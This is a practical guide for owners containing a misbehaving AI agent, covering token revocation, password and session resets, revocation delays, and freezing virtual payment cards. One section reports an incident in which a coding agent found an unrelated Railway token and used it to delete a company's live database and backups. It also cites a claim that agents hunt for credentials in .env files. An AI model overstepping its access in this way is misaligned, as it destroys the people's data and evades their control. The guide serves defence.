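A small team may have given its agent a machine account, which lets software open a shared vault with a long token instead of a master password. Locking everyone's apps doesn't affect this account, so someone has to revoke the token.

To revoke a service account's token in 1Password, an owner or administrator signs in on the website, opens Developer and then Service accounts, chooses the account and selects Revoke Token. 1Password's *Manage service accounts* states that this immediately removes the account's access to vaults. The nearby Rotate Token option is easy to misuse in a hurry because it creates a new token with the same permissions and lets the old one keep working for an hour or three days unless the administrator sets it to expire now.

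A team that can't tell which account the agent uses can switch off service account access for the whole vault. That also breaks every other program that reads the vault, such as a nightly backup, but it takes less time than finding the right account.

Bitwarden's Secrets Manager works similarly, and revoking a token stops any machine using it from retrieving secrets. A machine account can have several tokens, so the team should check for others. Some may be old, because tokens never expire by default, according to Bitwarden's *Access Tokens*.

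Revoking the tokens is better than deleting the machine account, at least on the first day. Bitwarden's *Machine Accounts* explains that deletion is permanent and that the account's page holds a timestamped log of every secret it accessed. The team will need that log to decide which secrets to rotate. 1Password offers a similar usage report for each service account.

### Keys the vault never held: the PocketOS database

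On 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent had been working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system meant for testing.

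The agent ran into a credential mismatch and looked for a way around it. VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that the agent found a token for Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data, in a file unrelated to its task. It used the token to send Railway a single request, which deleted the database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS.

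According to *A 9-Second API Call Took Down a Startup's Saturday Morning Operations* (2026), someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The company hadn't realised that Railway accepted it for any operation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advises some scepticism about the details, because part of the story comes from the agent's own account of what it did. It also notes that the company eventually got its data back.

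No one could have locked a vault in nine seconds, and a lock would have made no difference because the token was in an ordinary file and Railway would accept it from anyone who had it. Only Railway could disable the token, so someone at PocketOS would have had to revoke it there before the agent found it.

Agents may often find keys this way. Bitwarden's *Shadow AI agents are already in your organization* warns that an agent that needs a credential will search chat histories, password managers and `.env` files, the plain text files in which developers often keep keys. It adds that an agent told to ignore such a file will do so only until its task requires the contents. Bitwarden sells a remedy, so it has a reason to make the problem sound common, but the PocketOS agent did much the same thing.

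So the owner of an agent that can read files has to list every key in the folders it could open, as well as the passwords in the vault. Searching the project folders for files named `.env` is a reasonable start. 1Password's Developer Watchtower, a tool for businesses, looks for exposed credentials in these files, according to SiliconANGLE's *1Password aims to cut standing access risks for AI agents* (2026). Moving a key into the vault afterwards protects it from the next agent, but if the current agent may have read the key, the owner has to revoke it at the service that issued it.

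### Which passwords to rotate first

Which passwords need changing depends on how the owner gave the agent access. If the owner pasted passwords into a chat, all of those need changing. If the agent had an unlocked vault in its browser, the owner needs to change every password it used, and everything stored in the vault if the agent may have opened the vault's website. The setup keys behind one-time codes need replacing too, which means setting up two-factor login again on each site. With 1Password for Claude, the passwords never reached the model, so they can wait unless there is some other sign of a leak. The account's item usage history records each login the owner released.

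To save new passwords, the owner has to unlock the vault again, which could undo the containment. This is safer on a device the agent can't control, and only after disconnecting the agent or revoking its token. Mynavi News describes it as a convenience that a password changed in 1Password doesn't have to be updated separately for each agent. During an incident, this could give the agent the new password, and a machine account with a working token could fetch it without approval.

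A sensible order runs from the accounts that open other accounts down to those that open nothing else:

1. The main email account. Most websites send password reset links there, so anyone who can read the mailbox can take over the other accounts, including ones the owner has just secured.
2. The vault's master password, if the agent may have read it. Until that is done, the new email password is safer on paper than in the vault.
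3. Accounts that can move money, such as banks, payment services and shops with a saved card.
4. Keys that can delete data or run up bills, such as those for web hosting and cloud services. A company should do these straight after the email account, since a stolen shop login is a nuisance beside a deleted database.
5. Any other account that shares a password with one of these, followed by whatever else the agent used.

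An owner who has time to change only one password should change the one for their email, then check that the recovery address and phone number on the account are still their own, because someone who has changed those can reset the new password too.

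## Ending the logins and access tokens the agent already holds

Locking the vault doesn't log the agent out of anything, because after sign-in a website checks the session cookie instead of the password.

The owner has to end the session at the website, because clearing the cookies in the agent's browser deletes only the agent's copy. The website's record of the session stays valid, so anyone who has copied the cookie can go on using it. Agents also reach accounts without a browser, through apps the owner has connected or keys the owner has created, and the owner has to revoke each of these separately.

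| What the agent has | How the owner ends it | What may keep working |
|---|---|---|
| A logged-in browser session | Sign out of all devices in the account's security settings | Connected apps, and sessions at other websites |
| A connected app that the owner once approved | Remove the app's access in the account settings | At some services, access tokens already issued |
| An access or refresh token | Revoke it at the service that issued it | Access tokens that other servers accept without asking the issuer |
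| A key for a cloud service | Delete it in the service's console | The key itself for seconds or minutes, and any credentials issued from it |
| A machine account | Disable it in the administrator's console | Tokens already issued, until they expire |

For businesses, *The AI Agent Incident Response Runbook* (Nakash, 2026) recommends revoking the agent's own access first, because that is usually the fastest and most precise option. The next step is disabling the app for everyone, and the last is suspending the whole user account, though people often try that first. Nakash, a co-founder of the security company Reco, also advises saving a screenshot of the agent's permissions before removing them, unless the delay would let the damage grow. For an agent that is misusing its tools, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre similarly advises switching the tools off or making them read-only, and revoking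 or rotating the tokens behind them.

### What a password change ends

On most websites, an owner can't count on a password change to log the agent out. For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities* (2025), Krause, Suray and colleagues opened accounts on 111 popular websites and changed or reset the passwords. Of the 96 sites with an ordinary password change, 8 showed a message that all sessions would end, and another 12 showed one that some would. Other sites may end sessions without announcing it, but an owner who sees no such message should sign out of all devices as a separate step.

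Changing a Google password signs the account out everywhere except on devices the owner uses to confirm sign-ins, some devices with third-party apps that have account access, and smart home devices. The computer the agent is running on could be one of the devices used to confirm sign-ins. Google's *See devices with account access* explains how to sign out of each session under "Security & sign-in", then "Manage all devices". One computer may appear several times, because a new browser or a newly approved app can start a separate session. The owner should sign out of every entry with that computer's name.

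Changing a Google account's password cuts off most apps that can read the owner's mail, according to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. It doesn't cut off scripts built with Apps Script, Google's tool for small automations, even if they read mail. A mail program already connected over IMAP, a standard way of fetching mail, can stay connected until its token expires, usually within an hour.

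An app with access only to the calendar keeps that access after the account's password changes. Nylas' *Why do Google accounts with calendar scopes aren't turning invalid* calls this known Google behaviour. Notebookcheck concludes that, of the six ways a Google access grant can end, the owner directly controls only the removal of the app's access. Removing access is the right choice for a connected agent, whether or not the password also changes.

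When users change their own password on a Microsoft work account, Microsoft revokes the cookies and refresh tokens that came from signing in with the old one. Those that came from another method, such as a passkey, stay valid, as do the tokens of a "confidential client", an app that keeps a secret of its own on a server. Agents that run on a provider's servers are often confidential clients, so they may stay connected to a work mailbox after the user changes its password.

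The same tokens also survive a password reset that an administrator makes in the Azure portal. A reset from the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin center revokes them but leaves browser cookies from passwordless sign-ins valid. Explicitly revoking the user's sessions ends all of these cookies and refresh tokens, so it is the better choice in an emergency.

Personal Microsoft accounts have a "Sign out everywhere" option on the security dashboard. Microsoft warns that it can take up to 24 hours and doesn't sign out Xbox consoles. It's worth selecting immediately, but the owner can't rely on it alone to stop an agent that is sending email now.

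Signing in to another company's website with a Microsoft work account creates two sessions, one with Microsoft and one with the website. Microsoft can't directly revoke the website's session, and the website might not check back with Microsoft until that session ends. The owner has to sign out of each website separately.

### Access tokens and refresh tokens

A connected app usually holds two tokens. The access token opens the account and expires soon, while the refresh token lasts longer and gets the app new access tokens. Link, the Stripe wallet that can supply a card for the running shoes, works this way. Stripe's *Authorize your agent with Link Agent Wallet* sets out the steps for an agent that runs on a provider's servers:

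1. The provider sends the owner to Link, where the owner signs in and approves certain permissions, such as requesting payments.
2. Link returns a single-use code, which the provider's server has to exchange within ten minutes.
3. In return, the server gets an access token that lasts 3,600 seconds, or one hour, and a refresh token. The agent's requests to Link carry the access token.
4. Before the hour is up, the server sends Link the refresh token and gets a new pair. The old refresh token stops working.

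The fourth step can repeat without the owner, so waiting an hour for the access token to expire doesn't end the agent's access. Revoking the refresh token ends the whole grant, including the access tokens that Link issued from it, even if they haven't expired.

Stripe tells developers to revoke the grant and delete their own copies of the tokens when a customer disconnects the wallet. The revocation request includes a secret kept on the developer's server, so an owner who clicks "disconnect" in the agent's app is relying on the developer to send the request. The owner should also look for the connection in the Link account itself. Any card number that Link has already issued has to be dealt with separately.

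Copies of old refresh tokens are more dangerous at Microsoft than at Link. Microsoft's refresh tokens last 90 days by default for most apps, and using one to get a replacement doesn't cancel the original. If an agent wrote a refresh token to a log file a month ago, someone who finds the file may still be able to use the token. Revoking the user's sessions stops it from working.

### Tokens that work until they expire

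Not every service can withdraw an access token as Link does. ERNW's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains why, using Microsoft's sign-in system for organisations as an example. Some tokens are reference numbers, and a server that receives one has to look up its permissions with the issuer. Others contain the permissions, an expiry date and the issuer's digital signature. The server checks the signature and the date without contacting the issuer, so it accepts an unexpired token even if the issuer has revoked it.

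Entra ID issues self-contained tokens. After an administrator disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an ordinary access token can keep working for up to 90 minutes. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that nobody can revoke a Microsoft 365 access token, which expires after an hour by default.

Some access tokens can now be cut off before they expire. Microsoft's continuous access evaluation notifies services such as Exchange, its mail system, when an administrator disables an account or revokes its sessions, or when the password changes. The service then refuses the account's existing tokens. Microsoft aims for a nearly immediate response but says it can take up to 15 minutes.

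ERNW, a security company, measured the delay by triggering each type of event and sending a request every ten seconds until the service refused it. SharePoint and Teams usually refused within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes, even after an administrator had revoked the sessions. Microsoft Graph, which many apps use to reach mail and files, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. ERNW made only three measurements for each combination of service and event, so these times are approximate.

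The larger problem is that only 33 of the 740 Microsoft services whose tokens ERNW could inspect supported the system. The app also has to request a token that works with the system, which some of Microsoft's own apps don't do. Because Microsoft expects the notifications to end access when necessary, it lets some of these tokens last up to 28 hours. An administrator who doesn't know which kind of token the agent has should wait at least 90 minutes before assuming that its access to Microsoft services has ended.

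*Users Revoke Access* (Entra Diff, 2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that in June 2026 Microsoft added instructions for disabling an account and revoking its sessions in the admin center, without typing commands. The administrator clears "Account enabled" on the user's page, saves the change, and then selects "Revoke sessions". If the administrator only revoked the sessions, an agent that knows the password could sign in again.

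Disabling an account by mistake is more disruptive than locking a vault by mistake. After an administrator re-enables an account, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to accept it again, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. That delay is tolerable if only the agent uses the account, but irritating for an employee in the middle of a working day.

### Okta's stop control

A small team may manage its agents through Okta, whose software controls sign-in for businesses. To use what Okta calls the kill switch in its product for AI agents, an administrator has to separately disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the authorization server that issues its tokens. None of this happens automatically, even if the agent breaks a policy, so someone has to watch the alerts.

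With all three disabled, the agent can't get new tokens, but the ones it already has remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. A team that stops after the third step may think it has cut the agent off while the agent is still working. Disabling the authorization server could also affect other software that gets its tokens there, so the team should find out beforehand which software uses it.

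In a marketing announcement about securing agents, Okta says its Universal Logout feature can "instantly revoke all access tokens" across a company's systems. The support instructions are the safer guide in an emergency, though, because they explain what the administrator should disable and what will still work afterwards.

In July 2026, Okta (2026) announced a gateway that sits between agents and the tools they use. The gateway keeps the long-lived credentials and supplies a short-lived one when the agent calls a tool. Cutting an agent off at the gateway blocks its new connections without disturbing other agents or forcing anyone to change a password. When the gateway was announced, customers could only request access to a research release.

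### How long a deleted key keeps working

Deleting a key, like revoking a token, does not take effect immediately, because large cloud providers run many servers and the deletion takes time to reach all of them. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon ran ten trials over two days. In each, Leon created a key, deleted it, and sent three to five requests a second until none had succeeded for several minutes.

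| Google credential | Time from deletion to the last accepted request |
|---|---|
| Standard API key | 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16 |
| Newer Gemini API key | About 1 minute |
| Service account key, for a machine account | About 5 seconds |

Access faded unevenly. One minute after deletion, 79% of requests succeeded in one trial and 5% in another. Google nevertheless tells users in its console that a deleted key can no longer make requests. Leon reported the delay to Google, which declined to fix it. The ten trials covered only standard keys, and the other two figures come from smaller tests. Sending requests at a higher rate might also have revealed servers that accepted the key for longer.

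Leon recommends assuming that deleting a standard key takes 30 minutes. During that time, the owner can watch the key's use under "Enabled APIs and services" in Google's console. Google has refused any requests listed as "apikey:UNKNOWN", so they are less worrying than they look.

A program can use a service account key to get other, short-lived credentials. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for developers, warns that deleting the key doesn't revoke those. The agent may therefore still have access after the key is refused, so the five-second figure for service accounts may understate how long it takes to cut the agent off.

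Leon cites a finding by Eduard Agavriloae that deleted keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service, kept working for about four seconds and could be used to create new credentials in that time. A program could easily act that fast, though a person would struggle to. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* says that access changes don't take effect everywhere at once and tells developers to verify that a change has spread before relying on it. Because a deleted key may have been used to create others, the owner should check the AWS account afterwards for keys nobody recognises.

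### When a confirmation comes too early

A service can also confirm a revocation that some of its servers never enforce. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports a test of this on 16 rented machines. Eight were gateways, which pass an agent's requests to its tools, and each kept its own copy of the agent's permissions. Two others received revocation notices and each forwarded them to four gateways.

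The researchers then blocked one of the two from forwarding. It still confirmed and stored the notice, but its four gateways never received it and carried out all 112 requests that reached them, out of 225 in total. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and after the researchers rebuilt the system from scratch. In a smaller test, a live agent made 145 changes to files and databases after its access had supposedly ended. When forwarding worked, the gateways refused every request the agent made.

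Liu and colleagues caused the fault on purpose, and the share of requests that got through depended on how they divided the work between the machines, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. It is still a good reason for an owner to treat "access revoked" as progress and keep watching the account.

Some actions can still happen after the agent loses its access. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point to queued messages, scheduled jobs and credentials that the agent created from its original one. In their tests, a scheduled action still took effect after they cancelled the task, and after they withdrew the authority behind it. It failed only when the service that would carry it out had its own block. An email scheduled for tomorrow morning may go out even if the agent loses access to the mailbox today, so the owner has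 to cancel it in the mailbox.

Access is even harder to end when an agent has passed it on to other agents. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls revocation a largely unsolved problem when an agent can issue narrower tokens to its helpers without contacting the original service. The helpers may keep their access after the main agent loses its own. The paper suggests limiting each credential to a fixed number of uses, which caps the damage when revocation is late, but somebody has to set that limit before anything goes wrong.

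### Which logins to end first

The owner should work from a device the agent can't control, because signing in on the agent's own machine would create a new session in a browser the agent may be able to use.

**Email comes first**, as it does when rotating passwords, because the agent can use it to get back into the other accounts. Of the 109 websites where Krause and colleagues tested a password reset, 51 logged the user in automatically. An agent that still had access to the mailbox could therefore be back in a shop account a minute after the owner ended its session there. The owner should change the email password, sign out of all devices and remove any connected app that belongs to the agent. The owner should also check the forwarding rules, because a rule the agent created can keep sending mail elsewhere after the agent has lost access to the mailbox.

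**Money comes next**, including the Link connection. Ending a shop session prevents new orders from that session but doesn't cancel orders already placed.

**Files and code**, including cloud storage, shared documents and code-hosting services, can usually wait until then. As with passwords, the exception is when a company's agent can delete live data. The company should then cut off that access straight after email.

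Slow revocations are worth starting early, even for accounts low on the list. Deleting a Google key takes the owner a few seconds, but the key may not be fully disabled for up to 23 minutes, so the owner can delete it as soon as the mailbox is safe and deal with the bank while waiting.

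## Freezing and cancelling virtual payment cards

Freezing a card makes its issuer, the bank or company that provides it, refuse new purchases until the owner lifts the freeze. Cancelling closes the card permanently. Either should stop an agent from starting another purchase with that card number, but neither usually stops a purchase the issuer has already approved. If the agent ordered shoes a minute before the freeze, the freeze doesn't cancel the order, and the shop can still collect the money.

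### How a card payment works

When the agent submits the checkout form for the $131 running shoes, the shop sends an authorization request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the card's issuer. If a business issued the card through Stripe, Stripe checks that the account has enough money, that the card is active and that the purchase is within the card's spending limits, according to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*. The business can also have its own software approve or decline the purchase, within two seconds by default. A frozen or cancelled card is no longer active, so Stripe declines the purchase.

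If Stripe approves the purchase, it reserves the $131 (called a hold), and the purchase is pending. The shop often captures (collects) the payment when it ships the goods. On cards that businesses issue to their agents, the payment usually settles (becomes a final charge) within one or two days of the authorization, according to Stripe's *Issuing for agents*. The shop can capture the payment even if the card is no longer active, because the purchase was already approved.

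A hold can also end without a charge if the shop voids it, which releases the money, or if it expires. PEX, a payment card provider, generally keeps a hold until the charge posts or five business days have passed, but holds for hotels, car rentals and taxis can last up to 60 days.

Stripe allows for late captures, in which a shop collects the money after the hold has expired. A purchase that disappears from the pending list may therefore later appear as a charge, so the owner should get the shop to confirm that it has cancelled the order.

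### What a freeze or cancellation stops

Privacy, a company that issues virtual cards, lets customers pause a card or close it permanently. Both actions block only future authorizations. Privacy still honours earlier ones and can't cancel a payment that is pending or settling. It explains that the shop already has permission to collect the money, and only the shop can decide not to. PEX also warns that closing or blocking a card doesn't stop pending transactions. Stripe says that captures on approved authorizations "always succeed" for the cards it issues for businesses.

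Stripe's *Create and manage cards* states that Stripe "cancels all authorizations on canceled cards", which seems to contradict this. However, that page covers a different product, the prepaid debit cards that a business creates in Stripe's dashboard as part of Treasury, Stripe's service for holding and moving money, so both rules could be correct. The sentence may also mean only that Stripe declines "all subsequent purchase authorizations" after a cancellation, as the same page states. Cancelling a Treasury card might release a pending purchase, but the owner should contact the shop anyway.

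The rule that a capture always succeeds probably applies to the cards agents get through the Link wallet. The rule covers Stripe's Issuing system, and Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Stripe built Link's wallet for agents on that system.

| Type of charge | If the card is frozen | If the card is cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| New purchase | Declined | Declined |
| Pending purchase | Goes through | Goes through, except possibly on Stripe's Treasury cards |
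| Hotel adds to an approved amount | Normally declined, but the original amount stays approved | Normally declined, but the original amount stays approved |
| Subscription renewal | Depends on the issuer; American Express lets it through | Declined at Stripe |
| Purchase with the card saved in a phone wallet | Depends on the issuer; American Express lets it through | Should be declined |
| Capture without authorization | May go through | May go through |
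| Refund | Should arrive | Still arrives, often in a bank account or on a replacement card |

Hotels often add to a bill after the first authorization. In Stripe's example, a hotel holds $100 and then asks for another $20 for room service. The $20 is a new request, so the issuer can decline it, but the $100 stays approved. If an agent books an unwanted room, its owner can freeze the card to limit extra charges, but still has to cancel the booking with the hotel.

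Stripe allows recurring charges on expired cards, so an owner who wants to end them has to cancel the card. When an agent signs up for a free trial, the service may check that the card is valid by sending a request for no money, which Stripe approves by default if it passes basic security checks. The business that issued the card doesn't see these requests unless it asks Stripe to show them. Free trials may therefore be missing from the list of purchases until the first bill arrives, perhaps after the owner has lifted the freeze.

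A freeze can't block a capture without authorization, also called a force capture, because the shop submits the charge without first asking the issuer to approve it. A shop can also collect more than the issuer approved, as in Stripe's example of a $75 purchase that settles at $92. In some business setups, the card network may approve a purchase itself, even one that Stripe declined, if Stripe's systems don't respond in time. These cases are probably uncommon in ordinary online shopping, but they mean that a charge appearing after a freeze doesn't prove the agent is still active.

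A card doesn't have to stay open for refunds to arrive. Stripe says a cancelled card can still receive them in several situations, and Privacy sends them to the bank account or card that funded the purchase.

### The American Express freeze

Many kinds of charges can still go through on a frozen card. American Express's *What happens when I freeze my Card?* explains that freezing blocks new purchases but lets subscriptions and other recurring bills continue. Phone-wallet payments such as Apple Pay still work, as do some online purchases at shops where the card is saved. Offline purchases, such as those made on a plane, and delayed authorizations also go through.

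The exception for saved cards matters most with an agent, because an agent logged in to a shop that has the owner's American Express card on file may be able to keep ordering after the freeze. To prevent this, the owner also has to end the shop session or remove the card from the shop account.

American Express lifts a card freeze automatically after seven days. If the owner forgets about the freeze, any scheduled task that uses the card will then be able to charge it again.

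These rules suit someone who has mislaid a card and expects to find it, because the electricity bill still gets paid, but they are much less suitable for containing an agent that can find where the card is saved. Other issuers are stricter. A paused Privacy card stays paused until the owner unpauses it, and freezing a Stripe Treasury card blocks all authorizations. Because the rules vary, the owner should freeze the card first and then look up what the issuer still lets through.

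### What the agent pays with

A **reusable virtual card** works for any number of purchases within its limits, so it is the type that most needs freezing. If the agent has written the card number in a transcript or sent it to someone, anyone who has the number can also use the card. The owner can freeze the card in the issuer's app, and a business that issues cards through Stripe's software can set the card's status to inactive. Stripe suggests giving each agent its own card, so the business can cancel one without interrupting the other agents. It also suggests having an agent watch for unusual purchases and freeze the card. That could save time, but only if a different agent makes the purchases.

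A **single-use card** can be used until the agent has paid with it, after which there is nothing left to freeze. In a sample response that Stripe gives to developers, a card requested at 15:40 is valid until 03:40 the next morning. If the owner approves a purchase and then pauses the agent before it checks out, the agent may still have a working card when it resumes hours later.

A **payment token** stands in for the card number and works only under certain conditions. Stripe's shared payment token is for a particular seller, and the agent's software sends it directly to the seller's system. A Link Pay Token goes into a hidden field on checkout pages that use Stripe and lasts up to 30 minutes. Visa and Mastercard can also create tokens for agents from an ordinary card. These tokens may not appear in the owner's banking app, and the owner may have to withdraw them in the wallet or agent product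 that requested them.

Removing a saved card from an agent's app doesn't always stop the agent from spending from it. Crossmint, which provides payment tools to developers, lets an agent get separate permissions to spend from a saved card. According to Crossmint's documentation, those permissions keep working after the card is removed, until they expire. To end them immediately, someone has to revoke each permission or delete the agent. An owner who deletes the card first could wrongly think the spending has stopped, because the card no longer appears on the screen.

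### What owners can revoke at Visa and Mastercard

Under Visa Intelligent Commerce, an agent gets its own token for the owner's card. The owner confirms purchase instructions with a passkey, a login unlocked on a phone or computer with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN. Visa gives developers tools to manage the tokens after they are created.

A customer can also cancel an intended purchase, but the AI agent sends the request, according to the *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, a payments company that Visa owns. This works when a customer changes their mind, but it is a poor emergency stop because a paused agent can't send the request and a misbehaving one might not.

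It is less clear what a Mastercard customer can revoke directly. Basis Theory's *Agentic Credentials for Purchases*, a guide for developers who use its card storage service, describes enrolling a card, setting spending rules and getting a token for the agent. Mastercard has its own process for verifying the customer. With either network, the owner should look in the agent's app for a way to remove the card or withdraw the instruction, then call the bank that issued the card.

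The owner should ask the bank to block both the card and any tokens created from it. Phone wallets generally use tokens too, and American Express still allows phone-wallet payments on a frozen card, so freezing the card may not block every token.

Instructions that cover many purchases make this harder. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes someone who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The fourth purchase of the month might exceed the limit even though the card is valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, the standards body behind chip cards, has proposed a shared way for companies to handle such instructions and took public comments until 30 September 2026. For now, the owner has to withdraw a standing instruction in whichever product recorded it.

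### Link's agent wallet

Link is the payment system that owners of consumer agents are most likely to encounter. About 200 agents, including Muse and Grok Bot, used it in October 2026, according to Konrad (2026) in *Data*. Anthropic has also added it to Claude Duet, an app for small businesses (The Paypers, *Anthropic adds Stripe Link and MCP to Claude Duet*).

In the standard arrangement, the owner approves each purchase with a fingerprint, face scan or passkey. Link doesn't accept a password for this, so an agent that has read the owner's Link password can't use it to approve its own request. The approval limits only the amount, so an agent with permission to spend $131 on trail shoes could buy a different pair, by mistake or otherwise. It has to ask again to spend more.

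Once the owner approves, Link places a hold for that amount on the owner's own card or other payment method, so the owner may see a pending charge before the agent has bought anything. The shop's order history is better evidence of whether an order exists.

Link doesn't always use a single-use card. Stripe announced in September 2026 that Muse can pay with the owner's saved payment method at more than a million businesses that accept Link. Those purchases don't use a separate virtual card that the owner could cancel, so the owner has to disconnect the agent or deal with the saved payment method.

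An unanswered request can remain open after the owner pauses the agent. Link's help page gives the time limit as 30 minutes in one place and 10 in another. The agent's command for checking a request times out after 10 minutes by default, which may explain the shorter figure. The owner should decline the request instead of waiting for it to expire, because someone could still approve it without thinking.

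To disconnect an agent, the owner opens the Link app, goes to Connected Apps, selects the agent and taps Disconnect. The agent can then no longer request cards, and any open requests and virtual cards expire. Link Pay Tokens should stop working too, because they last only as long as the request behind them. Disconnecting is more useful than cancelling a single-use card, because an agent that is still connected could request another.

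Under Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2026), disconnecting an agent has no effect on transactions that are already approved or completed, and it may not stop recurring payments that the owner has approved. Read with the help page, the terms seem to mean that a card the agent hasn't used expires, but an order the shop has already authorized goes ahead. The shop then has up to seven days to capture the money before the authorization expires, and Link makes no charge if it doesn't. If the agent orders the shoes on Monday morning and the owner disconnects it that evening, the shop can still collect the $131 the following weekend.

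The agent also keeps any personal data that Link has already given it, which may include the owner's name, address and the last four digits of their cards. An agent on the owner's computer may also have a credential for reading the owner's financial accounts. That credential can last up to a year unless the owner revokes it, so uninstalling the agent without disconnecting it in Link can leave the credential active.

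### Whether Link lets agents spend without approval

Link appears to be starting to let agents spend without approval for each purchase, but its pages conflict on this. At the wallet's launch in April 2026, the owner had to review every request. Hill wrote that Stripe planned to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without further approval.

On 19 October, Exame's *Compras feitas por agentes de IA crescem 38 vezes em um mês* (2026) reported that every purchase still needed approval and that Link's website listed budgets as a future feature. Stripe's consumer terms, which took effect the next day, make the owner responsible for approving each request "to the extent required", which allows for purchases that need no approval.

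In early December, Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* said owners could approve each purchase or approve "a budget and let your agent handle the rest". Link's help page still said every purchase required biometric approval. Stripe may offer budgets only through certain agents, or one of the pages may be wrong.

BTC-ECHO's *Stripe setzt beim Bezahlen mit KI-Agenten auf Stablecoins* reported at the end of October that Stripe had also begun letting selected US users deposit money in advance for purchases by Instinct, an AI shopping service. Stripe converts the deposit into USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the US dollar, and the shop receives an ordinary card payment. Such a deposit would suit an agent that spends without asking, but it doesn't show that Stripe has dropped the approvals.

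During an incident, the agent may be spending even if the owner receives no approval requests. If the owner has ever approved a budget, the agent may be able to buy things without notifying the owner first. Disconnecting the agent is the safest response because it prevents new purchases through Link, whether they need individual approval or fall under a budget.

### What cancelling the virtual card doesn't reach

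If a shop has **the owner's main card** on file, an agent logged in there may still be able to pay with it after the virtual card is cancelled. The owner can remove the main card from the shop account, end the agent's session there, or freeze the main card. Ordering a replacement card may not be enough, because banks and card networks can automatically send the new card details to shops that have the old ones.

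If a customer tells Stripe by text message that they didn't make a purchase on a Treasury card, Stripe deactivates the card and, if it is virtual, automatically replaces it. An agent that can still open the Stripe dashboard may find the new card there, so the business should end the agent's dashboard access first.

**Bank payments** don't go through the card, so cancelling it doesn't stop them. When someone pays a shop from a bank account through Link, they authorize the shop to debit that account until they revoke the authorization. The owner has to revoke it with the shop or ask the bank to block the debit.

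Some business agents can also send money. The Paypers' *Stripe launches Treasury for AI agents* describes agents that pay invoices, convert currencies and move money between a company's accounts. The business decides what an agent can access and when a person has to approve a payment. The founder of Kubrio, a company with one employee, plans to let an agent pay contractors but will still approve every payment. If an agent that can make payments without approval misbehaves, the business should revoke the agent's connection to the account, because cancelling the company's cards won't stop a transfer.

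**Cryptocurrency** payments may not go through a card issuer that the owner can call to stop them. AWS lets agents pay for web content and other online services from wallets that hold stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value. Some of these wallets come from Privy, a company Stripe owns. To stop an agent from paying this way, the owner has to withdraw its permission to use the wallet. If the agent may have copied the wallet's private key, which is enough to authorize payments, the owner should also move the remaining money to a new wallet. A completed cryptocurrency transfer usually can't be reversed without the recipient's cooperation.

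### When to freeze and when to cancel

Freezing a card is usually a better first step than cancelling it, because the owner can unfreeze it after a false alarm. Freezing also gives the owner time to check whether anything important depends on the card, such as a phone bill or web hosting. With Link, the equivalent is to disconnect the agent, which the owner can reconnect later.

The owner should cancel a reusable card if:

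- the number may have leaked, for example into a transcript, a log file or a suspicious checkout page
- the agent has signed up for subscriptions or free trials that the owner can't identify
- the issuer's freeze lets through the charges the owner is trying to stop, or ends automatically

The owner has little reason to hesitate before cancelling a virtual card that only the agent uses. Cancelling a main card can interrupt household bills for several days, so freezing it may be better if the freeze blocks the relevant charges. Neither Privacy nor Stripe can reopen a cancelled card. Before cancelling, the owner should save a list of the card's pending purchases and note its last four digits, which will help the shop find the payments.

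### Whom to ask about a pending order

The owner should first ask the shop to cancel the order and void the authorization, which gives up the shop's claim to the money. The owner should do this before the shop ships the goods, preferably by phone or live chat, and not through a mailbox the agent can still use. If the shop agrees only to a refund, it may charge the $131 first and return it later.

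Link tells customers to contact the company behind the agent about the agent's mistakes, and the shop about problems with products or delivery. The company may be able to explain why the agent chose the wrong shoes, for example, but it usually can't cancel an order placed with a shop. If the shop doesn't answer within 48 hours, Link will review the case.

Link's support team handles duplicate charges, charges above the approved amount and charges that appear after the owner disconnects the agent. If an amount is pending but the shop has no record of an order or payment, the owner should ask the shop to confirm that in writing and send the confirmation to Link.

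If the shop refuses to cancel or has already shipped the shoes, the owner can return them under the shop's normal policy. The owner could also dispute the charge with the card issuer, but the outcome may depend on whether the agent's purchase counts as authorized.

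## Telling the bank, and who pays for what the agent bought

Calling the bank helps contain the agent and starts a refund claim. The bank can block a card or replace a login, and in the United States the call can also change who pays for later purchases. If a customer gives someone a debit card and that person overspends, the customer generally bears the loss until the customer tells the bank that the person may no longer use the card. Whether this rule covers AI agents is unsettled, but the owner is better off calling early either way.

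### The US rule for debit cards and bank accounts

Regulation E limits how much customers can lose to unauthorized payments from personal bank accounts, including debit and prepaid card purchases. Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, in the current text from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the customer starts it "without actual authority" and the customer gets no benefit from it.

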